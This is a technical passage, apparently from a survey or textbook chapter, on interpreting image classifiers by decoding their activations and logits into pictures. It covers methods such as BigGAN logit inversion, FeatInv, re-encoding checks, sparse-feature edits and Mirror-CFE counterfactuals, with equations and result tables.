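ClaDec requires training a decoder and its reference, which takes roughly as much computation as training the classifier, whereas Grad-CAM needs no preparation. Each additional layer requires a new pair. The quality of the pictures also depends on having enough data. On CIFAR-100, where even RefAE's pictures are poor, Schneider and Vlachos found that people could reliably make out only coarse differences in shape and colour.

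The basic recipe works on larger images and newer networks. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) used 115,000 photographs to train decoders, again with squared error, for frozen vision transformers that take images of 224 to 512 pixels a side. They compared SigLIP, which learns by matching images with text, with SigLIP2, which has the same architecture but is also trained on tasks such as writing captions and filling in hidden parts of an image. SigLIP2's activations gave better reconstructions at all four image sizes, which fits the idea that the training goal affects how much detail the activations keep.

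Allakhverdov and colleagues also edited the activations before decoding them. They found a single rotation of the patch tokens that swaps red and blue in the reconstructed picture, so the decoder can show the effect of an edit as well as the content of the original activations. But both networks are general-purpose encoders rather than classifiers, and the experiments do not test whether a decoder can reveal the evidence for a particular class.

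## Images reconstructed from class scores

A classifier's logits are the smallest set of activations one can decode. An ImageNet classifier produces 1,000 logits for each picture, whereas even a 64×64 colour picture has 12,288 values. Dosovitskiy and Brox still recovered colours and the rough positions of objects from AlexNet's logits, but their reconstructions were blurred. Teterwak and colleagues attributed the poor quality of such reconstructions to the decoder and replaced it with BigGAN, an image generator from 2018.

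### How the logits enter the generator

BigGAN is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator that produces pictures is trained against a discriminator that learns to tell them from real photographs. BigGAN normally receives a class label as a one-hot vector, with a one for the requested class and zeros for all others, and produces a picture of some member of that class. Teterwak and colleagues instead give it the full logit vector $z = f(x)$ that a frozen classifier produces for one photograph $x$. The generator also receives 120 random numbers, the noise $\epsilon$, and outputs the reconstruction $\hat{x} = G(z, \epsilon)$.

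The generator turns the noise into a 4×4 grid with many channels and doubles the grid's size four times, to 64×64. The logits enter at the normalisation steps along the way. Each step rescales a channel's values $y_k$ using their mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, and then multiplies and shifts them by amounts that small networks compute from the logits:

$$y'_k = \gamma_k(z)\,\frac{y_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k} + \beta_k(z)$$

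The same $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$ apply at every position in the grid, so the logits can influence the layout of the picture only indirectly, by strengthening some channels relative to others.

The discriminator receives a picture and a logit vector and gives the pair a score:

$$D(x, z) = (w + Wz)^\top \Psi(x)$$

Here $\Psi(x)$ is a list of features that a deep network computes from the picture. The part with $w$ scores how real the picture looks, and the part with $Wz$ scores how well it fits the logits. Training minimises two losses in alternation:

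$$\mathcal{L}_D = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(-1, D(\hat{x}, z)) - \min(1, D(x, z))\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_G = -\mathbb{E}\big[D(\hat{x}, z)\big]$$

The first loss pushes the scores of real photographs above 1 and those of generated pictures below −1. The second pushes the scores of generated pictures up.

Neither loss compares the reconstruction with the original pixel by pixel. If a handbag may or may not have a strap, ClaDec averages the two possibilities to grey, while BigGAN can draw a sharp strap for one noise value and no strap for another, because both images look real and fit the logits.

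### Comparing several samples

This variety helps show which details of a picture come from the logits. One can keep $z$ fixed, draw new noise several times and compare the pictures. Presumably, only the details that stay the same come from the logits. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) had already used this kind of sampling, with 1,024 pictures for each input.

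Shape, pose, size and position varied slightly among the BigGAN samples. Teterwak and colleagues also found many mirror images, with a dog's body sometimes to the left of its face and sometimes to the right, but the generator did not turn images upside down. This implies that the logits encode vertical orientation but not left-right orientation.

However, the conclusion about "up" is uncertain, because almost all animals in ImageNet are upright and the generator would probably draw them that way whatever the logits contained. When Teterwak and colleagues rotated photographs by 90 degrees before decoding them, the animals came out badly distorted, while textures such as background brush survived fairly well. We can't tell from the reconstructions whether the classifier, the generator or both failed on these unusual pictures.

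A detail can be the same in every sample because the logits specify it or, as with ClaDec, because nearly all images with those logits share it. The generator may also ignore the noise and produce one default version of the detail. Teterwak and colleagues acknowledge that their samples may miss subtle variations if the discriminator has not learned to detect them.

Samples from a generator also leave out images that are possible but unnatural. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) uses classifiers that discard information only in the last step, so they can be run backwards exactly. This makes it possible to compute the image that has the logits of one picture and the discarded content of another. Very different images can share the same logits, and a generator trained to produce realistic photographs is unlikely to produce most of them.

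The rule can also fail in the other direction. A detail that the logits specify may still vary if the generator has not learned to use that information, or if its design makes the information hard to use, as with layout here.

Changing the original photograph is a better test than changing the noise. Dosovitskiy and Brox took a picture of a red apple, recoloured it green and blue, and decoded AlexNet's logits for all three versions. The reconstructions had the right colours. A decoder that was only filling in a typical apple would not make it blue, so the colour must have come from the logits.

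### What survives besides the category

Teterwak and colleagues decoded three ImageNet classifiers: an ordinary ResNet-152, a ResNet-152 trained to resist adversarial attacks, and the older Inception-V3. They trained a separate generator for each classifier and tested it on new photographs. At a quick glance, the reconstructions resemble the originals. They usually preserve colours, textures and the general type of background, but they don't preserve left-right orientation, exact positions, background details or the number of objects. For example, a reconstruction may show more or fewer hockey players or dogs than the original.

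The researchers suggest that orientation and position disappear because the classifiers were also trained on mirrored and shifted copies of each picture. Average pooling before the last layer probably contributes, since it removes the position of each activation. The reconstructions cannot show how much each cause contributes. Spiridonov and colleagues point out that inverting a whole image mixes the effects of every layer with the decoder's prior.

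To measure quality, Teterwak and colleagues showed four people 64 photographs, each with two reconstructions, and asked which was closer to the original. They also computed LPIPS, a distance between images based on a neural network's features. The table includes a decoder from 2016, which they retrained on the robust ResNet's logits.

| Reconstructions compared | Chosen as closer | LPIPS distance |
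|---|---|---|
| BigGAN / 2016 decoder, both from the robust ResNet | 87.5% / 12.5% | 0.314 / 0.309 |
| Robust ResNet / ordinary ResNet | 76.5% / 23.5% | 0.314 / 0.376 |
| Ordinary ResNet / Inception | 52.7% / 47.3% | 0.376 / 0.388 |

People strongly preferred BigGAN to the older decoder, although the older decoder scores slightly better on LPIPS, probably because it was trained to minimise a very similar distance. People preferred ResNet to Inception in about 135 of 256 judgements, which could easily be chance. The study measured only overall similarity, so the findings about particular properties such as pose and background are based on looking at examples.

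### Ordinary and robust networks

An adversarial example is an image with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier give the wrong label. Adversarial training adds such examples to the training data with their correct labels, which makes the network more robust to them. In the table, the robust ResNet does clearly better than the ordinary one. Its reconstructions also change less when the noise changes. Without retraining, its generator reconstructed handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-100 photographs much better than the ordinary network's generator did.

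Earlier researchers found that searching for an image with matching activations works better on robust networks. This could be because robust networks' activations contain more information, or just because their gradients guide the search better. BigGAN doesn't use the classifier's gradients, so its results favour the first explanation, but they don't prove it, because the information in the ordinary network's logits may just be harder for this generator to extract.

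Newer work shows the same pattern in a different kind of inversion, attacks that reconstruct the faces of the people a classifier can identify. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) cut the success of these attacks from 84% to 6.5% by training a ResNet-152 to rely on non-robust features, which predict the label but mean nothing to people.

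Teterwak and colleagues also decoded adversarial examples. Reconstructions from the robust network stayed about as faithful as before, even when the attack had changed the predicted label. Some reconstructions from the ordinary network changed with the label. In one, a fire engine changed colour and shape and no longer looked like a fire engine.

### Misclassified images

Teterwak and colleagues found that reconstructions of misclassified photographs look about as faithful as the rest. They conclude that such errors come from badly placed boundaries between classes rather than from a mistaken representation of the image. ClaDec, by contrast, reconstructed some misclassified sandals as sneakers.

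Their follow-up test qualifies this. They fed reconstructions of 500 images from 50 classes back into the classifier and checked whether it gave them the same label as the originals. With the robust network, the labels matched for 54% of correctly classified images but only 35% of misclassified ones. The figures for the ordinary network were 49.3% and 29.9%. Misclassified images may simply lie closer to a boundary, where a small reconstruction error can change the label. But even for correctly classified images, about half the reconstructions got a different label. So the generator often fails to preserve the predicted class, even though the logits always contain it.

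Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, found a much larger difference for harder images. They trained 60 robust ResNet-18 networks by six methods and identified 5,217 training images that all 60 misclassified. When they inverted one network's internal features, images that all the networks classified correctly gave clear reconstructions, while the misclassified ones gave noise or distorted shapes. This comparison also rests on examples, and the images are more extreme than ordinary test errors, but it suggests that some mistakes begin with a poor representation. A strong generator could hide a poor representation because it can produce a plausible image from almost any input. Even Dosovitskiy and Brox's simpler decoder produced somewhat realistic pictures from random activations.

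### Making the reconstruction match the logits

*Surjective Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (Ehrlich, Arad and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer method, which uses a classifier with a built-in inverse that can produce an input for any logit vector. The method combines this classifier with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. At each step, it adjusts the picture so that its logits move towards those of the original photograph. This produces sharp 256×256 pictures from 1,000 ImageNet logits. Ehrlich and colleagues describe each picture as one sample from the many images with those logits, which need not resemble the original in other ways.

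Ehrlich and colleagues compared their method with one that steers the same diffusion model using the gradients of an ordinary ResNet. A separate classifier then listed its five most likely labels for each original and each reconstruction. The lists overlapped by 49% for the new method and by up to 71.6% for the gradient method. But the gradient method's pictures were less realistic by a standard statistical measure, and the researchers report that these pictures often get the right label without depicting the object. A matching label, even from a second classifier, is therefore weak evidence that a reconstruction shows what the logits contain. The new method also works only with its own specially built classifier, so we can learn little from its pictures about the networks most people use.

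### Shifting, scaling and editing the logits

Teterwak and colleagues also changed the logits before decoding them, while holding the noise constant. They first added the same number to every logit, which does not change the softmax probabilities. With the robust network, shifts of up to 0.3 in either direction mainly changed the picture's contrast and sharpness, but larger shifts merged three hockey players into one. Conversely, brightening or sharpening a photograph shifts its logits systematically.

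The grass in the example from the first section works the same way, because it raised both logits equally. So some of what a decoder recovers from the logits cannot affect the prediction.

Multiplying all the logits by a constant between 0.5 and 2 changes the classifier's confidence but not the order of the classes. With the robust network, this again changed little besides contrast and sharpness, so the content of the picture seems to depend on the ratios between logits. With the ordinary network, the content also changed slightly. For example, a coral reef took on a different shape.

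Adding a separate random number to each logit changed the content of the reconstructed images for both networks, and far more for the ordinary one. Teterwak and colleagues suggest that this is because the ordinary network's logit vectors lie closer together within each class. They measured an average distance from the class mean of 42.33 for the ordinary network and 43.78 for the robust one. This 3% difference seems too small to explain why the ordinary network's images changed so much more.

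None of these edits tests the effect of a particular class, which would mean raising or lowering a single score and seeing what changes in the picture. Ehrlich and colleagues did something similar with a network that scores portraits for 40 attributes. They set the target for one attribute, such as eyeglasses, to two standard deviations above its average and left the others free. The resulting faces wore glasses but differed in other ways. Because these pictures start from noise rather than a photograph, they illustrate what the score represents but not why a given portrait received it.

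### Information in the scores of losing classes

A one-hot label specifies only which class BigGAN should draw, so the extra detail in these reconstructions has to come from the exact values of the logits. The logit of a losing class can supply some of it, as in the small example, where the logits were 1 for cat and 3 for dog. If $F^1$ and $F^2$ are the average activations for pointed ears and long muzzles, the dog logit gives the equation $-F^1 + 2F^2 = 3$. A picture with no pointed ears fits it ($F^1 = 0$, $F^2 = 1.5$), and so does one with strong ear activations ($F^1 = 5$, $F^2 = 4$). The cat logit adds $3F^1 - F^2 = 1$, and the only solution to both equations is $F^1 = 1$ and $F^2 = 2$. Adding the cat logit therefore makes it possible to infer that the picture contains pointed ears, while the Grad-CAM map for dog is blank where they are.

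In a real network with average pooling, a CAM for the winning class uses only that class's weights, so it can't show the information in the other 999 logits. For example, a high score for "pomegranate" and a low one for "Granny Smith" would suggest that an apple is red, even if neither class wins.

Dosovitskiy and Brox tested this with their apple pictures. They decoded AlexNet's logits once with only the five highest kept and once with those five set to zero. Reconstruction quality depended little on the top five and mostly on the other 995. The comparison somewhat favors the 995, because they can hold more information than five numbers can. The decoder had also been trained only on complete vectors.

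In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. These models have a logit for every word or word fragment they can produce. The researchers asked the models whether a picture of simple shapes contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere, and requested a one-word answer. They then trained linear classifiers, called probes, to predict properties of the picture from the logits, with a new probe for each number of logits used. The table shows results for one of the three models, Qwen3-VL-8B.

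| Input to the probe | Colour of the object | Size of the object | Average error in counting other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| "Yes" and "no" only | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| All variants of "yes" and "no" (10–13 logits) | 36% | 65% | 1.67 |
| Top 30–40 logits | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| Top 500–600 logits | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |
| Activations of the best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |

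Probes can predict almost nothing about the object's colour or size from the two logits that determine the answer. With a few dozen more logits, they predict colour about as well as they do from the model's internal activations, and with several hundred they can also give a fair estimate of how many other objects there are. The question sometimes included the colour, which makes it easier to predict, but the probes could also recover properties that the question didn't mention. The probes output only a category or a number, so no image generator could have filled in missing details.

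These models are not plain image classifiers, and Fedzechkina and colleagues stress that a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. The softmax formula illustrates this difference for a classifier's losing scores, which affect the winning class's probability only through the sum of their exponentials, $\sum_{k \neq c} e^{f_k}$. Two photographs with the same winning logit and the same sum give the winning class the same probability, even if their individual losing scores differ greatly.

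## Diffusion models that decode feature maps before and after an edit

Neukirch and colleagues decode a classifier's activations just before average pooling to keep information about positions. Their method, FeatInv, uses a pretrained diffusion model to turn the whole stack of channels, which they call the feature map, into a natural-looking picture. A user can also edit the feature map first and compare the pictures from before and after the edit.

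### From a feature map to a picture

The diffusion model is MiniSD, a version of the text-to-image generator Stable Diffusion that produces 256×256 pictures. It works on a 32×32 grid, where a network predicts the noise to remove at each step. FeatInv keeps this network's weights fixed and adds a second branch, a design known as ControlNet, to bring in the classifier's activations:

1. The frozen classifier turns a photograph into its last feature map, which for ResNet-50 is a grid of 7×7 cells with 2,048 channels.
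2. Interpolation stretches the grid to 32×32 cells, so that each cell keeps its place in the picture.
3. A small convolutional network reduces the 2,048 channels to 320, the number MiniSD uses internally.
4. A trainable copy of MiniSD's own blocks processes the result and adds its outputs to those of the frozen blocks at several depths.
5. After 50 steps of noise removal, the model outputs a picture.

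The layers that connect the branch to MiniSD start with zero weights, so the untrained system behaves exactly like MiniSD. The system is trained to predict the noise added to a photograph, the standard objective for diffusion models, with the photograph's feature map as an extra input. Three passes through ImageNet took 45 to 60 hours on two GPUs, and each combination of classifier and layer needs its own branch. The objective doesn't compare the classifier's activations for the finished picture with the original ones, so any match comes indirectly, from learning which pictures go with which feature maps.

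MiniSD also expects a text prompt, and FeatInv always uses the same one, "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image". Neither the prompt nor the training of the branch includes a class label, so FeatInv is not class-discriminative by itself. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the decoder receives one feature map and treats it the same way whichever animal the user is asking about. The user can specify a class only by choosing which part of the activations to strengthen or remove before decoding.

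### How closely the pictures match

Neukirch and colleagues decoded the feature maps of ten validation photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and ran the reconstructions through the classifier again. For each grid cell, they computed the cosine similarity between the original and new activations, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. They also checked whether the classifier's top label for the original was its top label, or among its top five, for the reconstruction. FID measures realism as the statistical distance between generated and real pictures, so lower is better. The table covers ResNet-50, ConvNeXt (a newer CNN) and SwinV2 (a vision transformer).

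| Classifier | Decoder's input | Cosine similarity | Same top label | Label in top five | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Feature map | 0.40 | 63% | 87% | 12.3 |
| ConvNeXt | Feature map | 0.61 | 76% | 94% | 7.1 |
| SwinV2 | Feature map | 0.57 | 81% | 95% | 11.6 |
| ResNet-50 | Pooled activations | 0.09 | 22% | 47% | 26.4 |
| ConvNeXt | Pooled activations | 0.18 | 18% | 42% | 31.0 |
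| SwinV2 | Pooled activations | 0.14 | 23% | 47% | 36.2 |

Reconstructions from the full feature maps of ConvNeXt and SwinV2 look very similar to the photographs, down to colours and small details. Those from ResNet-50 usually keep the objects and layout but change colours and textures. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this mainly to a difference between older and newer architectures. Training also plays a part, since a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe reached a similarity of 0.50. Picture size differs too: ResNet-50 takes pictures 224 pixels wide and SwinV2 takes 384, which gives SwinV2's decoder a finer grid.

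The activations match less closely than the pictures suggest, with a cosine similarity of 0.61, or an angle of about 52 degrees. The label agreement looks better but is weak evidence, because a generator that receives only the category can achieve most of it. When the researchers had MiniSD draw each class from its name alone, without a feature map, ResNet-50 gave 68% of the pictures the intended label, compared with 63% agreement for pictures decoded from its own feature maps. For ConvNeXt and SwinV2, the figures were 71% and 72% for pictures drawn from names, and 76% and 81% for decoded ones. The two tests differ slightly, because the decoded pictures have to match the label of a real and possibly ambiguous photograph.

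SwinV2, a different classifier, kept its top label for 80% of the pictures decoded from ConvNeXt's feature maps, while ConvNeXt kept its own for 76%. This rules out pictures that fool only the network they came from, but it also means we can learn little about ConvNeXt in particular from the labels.

### Why pixel loss gives averages and a generator gives samples

Training on pairs of activations and pictures with squared pixel error gives averages, as with ClaDec. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, train a generator on the same kind of pairs with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. A straight path runs from a random starting point $z_0$ to a compressed version $z_1$ of a real picture, with $z_t = (1-t)z_0 + t z_1$. A network learns the direction of travel at each point, given the feature map $A$. This also minimises a squared error, so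 the network also learns an average, but an average of directions:

$$v^*(z,t) = \mathbb{E}[\,z_1 - z_0 \mid z_t = z,\ A\,]$$

At $t=0$, the random starting point gives no information about the final picture beyond what $A$ provides, so a single step across the whole distance ends at $\mathbb{E}[z_1 \mid A]$, which is again a blurred average. After a short step, however, the current point is more compatible with some pictures than others, so the next direction averages over fewer candidates. With enough steps, the path ends at a single sharp picture.

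Perera and colleagues start from a distribution predicted from the feature map instead of from pure noise. The distribution is centred on the expected image and is wider where the activations constrain the image less. They tested the method on five networks with 512×512 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the results for ConvNeXt. PSNR measures agreement between pixels (higher is better), and feature distance is one minus the cosine similarity after re-encoding.

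| Method | PSNR | LPIPS | FID | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perera and colleagues, one step | 21.9 | 0.421 | 50.8 | 0.105 |
| Perera and colleagues, 20 steps | 20.8 | 0.171 | 4.2 | 0.052 |
| FeatInv, retrained | 15.2 | 0.346 | 8.7 | 0.073 |

The one-step average has the best pixel agreement and the worst score on every other measure. Its activations are also the furthest from the originals, because the average of many pictures that share certain activations may not have those activations.

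FeatInv scored highest for all five networks on MUSIQ, which rates a picture's quality without reference to an original. But its LPIPS distance from the originals was roughly twice that of the new method, so its pictures were less faithful to them. Perera and colleagues retrained FeatInv on about 68,000 photographs, far fewer than in the original work, so the table may understate its performance.

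They also compressed ConvNeXt's feature maps heavily and retrained the decoders. ConvNeXt's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but the LPIPS distance for their own method rose from 0.171 to 0.353. Much of the detail that a good decoder recovers therefore matters little for predicting the label.

### The re-encoding check

Re-encoding means running the decoded picture through the classifier and comparing the activations, not just the label. Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021) did this for RCDM, the forerunner of FeatInv, in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*. RCDM is a diffusion model trained to draw pictures from a network's pooled activations, which enter through the normalisation steps, as the logits do in BigGAN. They re-encoded each generated picture and ranked the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs by how close their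 activations were to the generated picture's. The photograph that had supplied the activations had an average rank between 1.00 and 1.16 for DINO, SwAV, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, four methods of training networks without labels, compared with 5.65 for a network trained on labels.

A good rank doesn't guarantee a close match. In *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025) measured the distances themselves for 200 photographs and a ResNet-50 classifier. The squared distance from the target activations averaged 277 for RCDM's pictures and 71 for the nearest other photograph in the dataset. So a photograph of something similar would usually have illustrated the activations better than the generated picture did.

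Shirahama and colleagues re-encode the picture during decoding. Their method estimates the finished picture at each step, runs it through the classifier and adjusts the noise prediction to reduce the distance to the target. This brought the average squared distance down to 8.6, and in all but five cases the result was closer to the target than any other photograph was. The method needs no training, but one picture takes about two and a half hours on a consumer GPU.

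However, 17% of the human ratings for these ResNet-50 pictures were "unrecognisable". A search can find pictures that produce the intended response in the network without showing the object, as with the gradient method that Ehrlich and colleagues tested. Once a decoder minimises the distance, a small distance is no longer independent evidence that the picture is right.

### What a strong prior can hide

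Re-encoding also misses any invented detail to which the classifier doesn't respond. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) took details from one MRI scan, including abnormalities that clinicians had marked, and pasted them into another so that the scanner's measurements would hardly change. The altered scans looked realistic, but when a neural network reconstructed images from the measurements, those images showed no trace of the added details. Similarly, if a classifier's activations are the same for two dogs and three, pictures of either number pass the re-encoding check. The check can show that a picture is compatible with the activations, but not that the activations specify everything in it.

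Researchers who reconstruct what people saw from their brain activity use similar diffusion models and have met the same problem. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) found that these methods produce realistic pictures but generalise poorly. According to *Phantom Evidence* (2026), the brain signal may supply only a category, while the generative prior fills in the rest. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) found that a typical picture of the right category can score well on feature similarity and on tests of category identification. Researchers have obtained convincing reconstructions even from randomised brain data by drawing many samples and keeping the best. Comparing several samples, as with BigGAN, therefore helps only if the researcher shows all of them, and even then it doesn't expose details that the prior fills in the same way every time.

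*BrainBits* (2024) recommends reporting both a floor (what the generator achieves without the signal) and a ceiling (what it would achieve with perfect information). The pictures MiniSD generates from class names provide such a floor for FeatInv. ResNet-50's reconstructions don't score above this floor on label agreement.

Reconstructions from ConvNeXt and SwinV2 usually show the bird in the right place and the background in the right colour. MiniSD can't infer these details of a particular photograph from its prior and a class name, so the feature maps must supply them. The evidence is much weaker for fur, leaves and other fine texture, because a diffusion model can draw these convincingly from almost no information. When Neukirch and colleagues decoded artworks, which differ in style from ImageNet photographs, the content survived fairly well but the style changed more than it did for photographs.

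### Choosing what to edit

To select a part of the feature map, Neukirch and colleagues use a method from Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*. MCD collects the activation vectors of many grid cells, sorts them into clusters, and describes each cluster by a few directions in activation space. Each set of directions is a concept, and one more component holds whatever the concepts don't cover. Every activation vector then splits into one part per concept. If $F^{(l)}$ is the part of the pooled activations that belongs to concept $l$, the logit of class $c$ splits in the same way (again leaving out a constant):

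$$f_c = \sum_l w^c \cdot F^{(l)}$$

To explain a chosen class, the user can search for concepts only in photographs of that class and use the weights $w^c$ to find each concept's exact contribution to the class's logit.

FeatInv-Viz, the editing version of FeatInv, reduces one concept to 25% of its strength throughout the feature map. It then decodes the original and edited maps from the same random noise, so that the two pictures don't differ by chance. It measures how much each pixel changes and takes the median over five noise samples. For photographs of indigo buntings, a blue songbird, Neukirch and colleagues split ConvNeXt's activations into three concepts. Weakening one concept mainly changed the sky and background, weakening another mainly changed the bird's head and breast, and weakening the third mainly changed branches and leaves. The resulting maps of pixel changes have much finer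 detail than an enlarged 7×7 heatmap, but the evidence consists of a few examples.

A visible change in the decoded picture doesn't show that the concept matters for the prediction. In the cat and dog example from the first section, weakening the grass channel would make the grass fade but leave dog's logit 2 above cat's. Cutting the muzzle channel to a quarter would also alter the picture, but it moves the logits from 11 for cat and 13 for dog to 12.5 and 10, so the prediction changes from dog to cat. FeatInv-Viz should therefore report the change in the logits, including those of rival classes, next to each pair of pictures.

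Edited activations may also lie outside the range that the decoder learned from. Neukirch and colleagues found that weakening a concept worked better than strengthening it, and they suspect that strengthened activations become larger than any in the training data. They also blended the feature maps of two photographs, decoded the blend, and re-encoded the resulting image. The re-encoded feature maps typically matched the blend worst when the two photographs were mixed equally. The decoder still produces an image in such cases, so they call for a way to detect unsuitable feature maps.

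Bordes and colleagues had made similar edits with RCDM. Starting from a photograph of a dog wearing clothes, they found the activations it shared with its nearest neighbours and set them to zero. The decoded pictures showed various clothes and no dog. When they instead replaced those activations with the values from a photograph of a dog without clothes, the pictures showed that dog in various outfits. They report that this works better with networks trained without labels, because classifiers remove most of the information they don't need to predict the label.

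### Edits with a known answer

Allakhverdov and colleagues tested edits whose correct result they knew in advance. For their colour experiment, they swapped the red and blue channels in 1,024 photographs and encoded both versions. They then computed the single rotation that best mapped the original photographs' patch tokens to those of the swapped versions. Applying the rotation twice had to restore the original tokens, just as swapping the channels twice restores the original photograph. On new photographs, decoding the rotated tokens gave almost the same picture as swapping the channels before encoding and decoding.

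This is a stronger test than looking at an edited picture, because the result can be compared with a correct answer. The decoder was also trained without information about the edit. It was trained with squared error, so it had no powerful image generator to fill in details.

A second edit reduced the blue channel by 10%. A linear map of the tokens reproduced this edit, and applying the map repeatedly removed more and more blue, as the researchers predicted. They also fitted a linear map from the tokens of greyscale photographs to those of the colour versions. It gave plausible colours to skin, grass, trees and sky, but was reliable only for things that nearly always have the same colour. These colours come from the pairs used to fit the map, since the greyscale photograph doesn't contain them.

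### Strengthening and weakening sparse features

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tested whether pictures decoded from edited activations help explain individual features. They obtained the features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each patch token as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case about 32 out of 16,384. People usually interpret such a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. But if white tail feathers always appear on birds with raised tails, those images can't show whether the feature responds to the colour or the pose.

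The researchers' method, RecSAEI, changes one feature and decodes the result. If feature $k$ has activation $z_{p,k}$ at patch $p$ and direction $d_k$ in activation space, the patch token $a_p$ becomes

$$a'_p = a_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_{p,k}\, d_k$$

Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature, $\gamma = 1$ changes nothing, and values above 1 strengthen it. Adding only the difference leaves the rest of the token intact, including anything the sparse autoencoder fails to capture. The edit applies only to the patches where the feature is most active. The decoder, RAEv2, is a separate trained network. Gu and colleagues avoid diffusion models because their repeated noise removal makes it less certain that a change in the picture comes from the edit.

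For the test, they chose 1,000 features and five pairs of photographs for each. The photographs in a pair were very similar overall, but one activated the feature much more. They gave GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, some evidence about the feature and asked it to pick the photograph with the higher activation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for features from two vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. Guessing would score 50%. NABirds and CUB are collections of bird photographs.

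| Photographs and network | Description in words | Top-activating examples | Top examples and edited pictures | Top and low-activating examples | All three kinds of picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
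| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Adding edited pictures to the top-activating examples improved the score in seven of eight cases, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. The exception was DINOv3 on ImageNet, where the score fell by 3.3 points. Adding photographs with low activation instead helped in all eight cases, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. Using edited pictures as well as these photographs added another 0.4 to 1.8 points, except again for DINOv3 on ImageNet. The edited pictures seem to contain some information that real examples lack, especially about fine distinctions between birds or cars, but the low-activation photographs helped more and need no decoder.

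Each score is based on 5,000 pairs, so chance alone could shift it by more than half a point, and the consistency of the gains matters more than any single gain. A control with edits to an unrelated feature would help show whether the gains come from the content of the edits or just from seeing more pictures. The result also comes from testing a language model, and people might use the pictures differently.

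When Gu and colleagues re-encoded the edited pictures, single patch features had moved in the intended direction in only 64.4% of cases. Features of DINOv3's summary token, an extra vector that collects information from the whole image, had done so in 87.0%. The decoder can't use this token, so the researchers compute which patch features influence the target most and edit those together. The same calculation would work with a class logit as the target and would make the edit class-discriminative, but these experiments use general-purpose encoders without class scores.

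The summary token also shows how much of an edit can be lost in decoding. When Gu and colleagues pushed the patch tokens directly along the target's gradient, the target rose by 342.5 inside the network, but after decoding and re-encoding it was 18.5 lower than without the edit. An edit of the same size through 256 patch features raised the target by 99.8 inside the network and by 33.9 after re-encoding.

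## Moving features across a class boundary

An edit can also come from the classifier's own weights, so it targets a particular class from the start. *Looking in the mirror* introduced one such method, Mirror-CFE, which moves a picture's features straight through the boundary between two classes and decodes several points along the way. The pictures decoded beyond the boundary are meant to be counterfactuals, changed versions of an input that the classifier assigns to another class.

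### Reflection in the decision boundary

Let $\mathbf{h}$ (in bold, to distinguish it from the head) be the pooled activations of a picture that the classifier assigns to class $s$, and let $t$ be the class the user asks about. With a linear head, the gap between the two logits is

$$f_s - f_t = w\cdot\mathbf{h} + b, \qquad w = w^s - w^t,$$

where $b$ is the difference between the two classes' constants. The classifier prefers $s$ when this score is positive and $t$ when it is negative, so the boundary consists of all points where it is zero. The shortest way there runs along $w$. Moving by $-\lambda w$ lowers the score by $\lambda|w|^2$, so $\lambda = (w\cdot\mathbf{h}+b)/|w|^2$ reaches the boundary. Going twice as far gives the mirror image:

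$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - 2\,\frac{w\cdot\mathbf{h}+b}{|w|^2}\,w$$

The new score is the old one minus twice itself, so it has the same size and the opposite sign.

If $w=(3,4)$, $b=0$ and $\mathbf{h}=(2,1)$, the score is $3\times2+4\times1=10$ and $|w|^2=25$. The reflection subtracts $(2\times10/25)\times(3,4)=0.8\times(3,4)=(2.4,\,3.2)$, which gives $\mathbf{h}'=(-0.4,\,-2.2)$ and a score of $-1.2-8.8=-10$. Mirror-CFE also uses the points in between, with a step factor $k$ that runs from 0 at the original to 1 at the reflection. The score at step $k$ is $(1-2k)$ times the original score.

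| Step $k$ | Features | Score | Probability of $t$ rather than $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 10 | 0.005% |
| 0.4 | (1.04, −0.28) | 2 | 12% |
| 0.5 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | (0.56, −0.92) | −2 | 88% |
| 1 | (−0.4, −2.2) | −10 | 99.995% |

The features move at a steady rate, but most of the change in the classifier's confidence happens within a fifth of the path. The switch is more abrupt when the original prediction is more confident.

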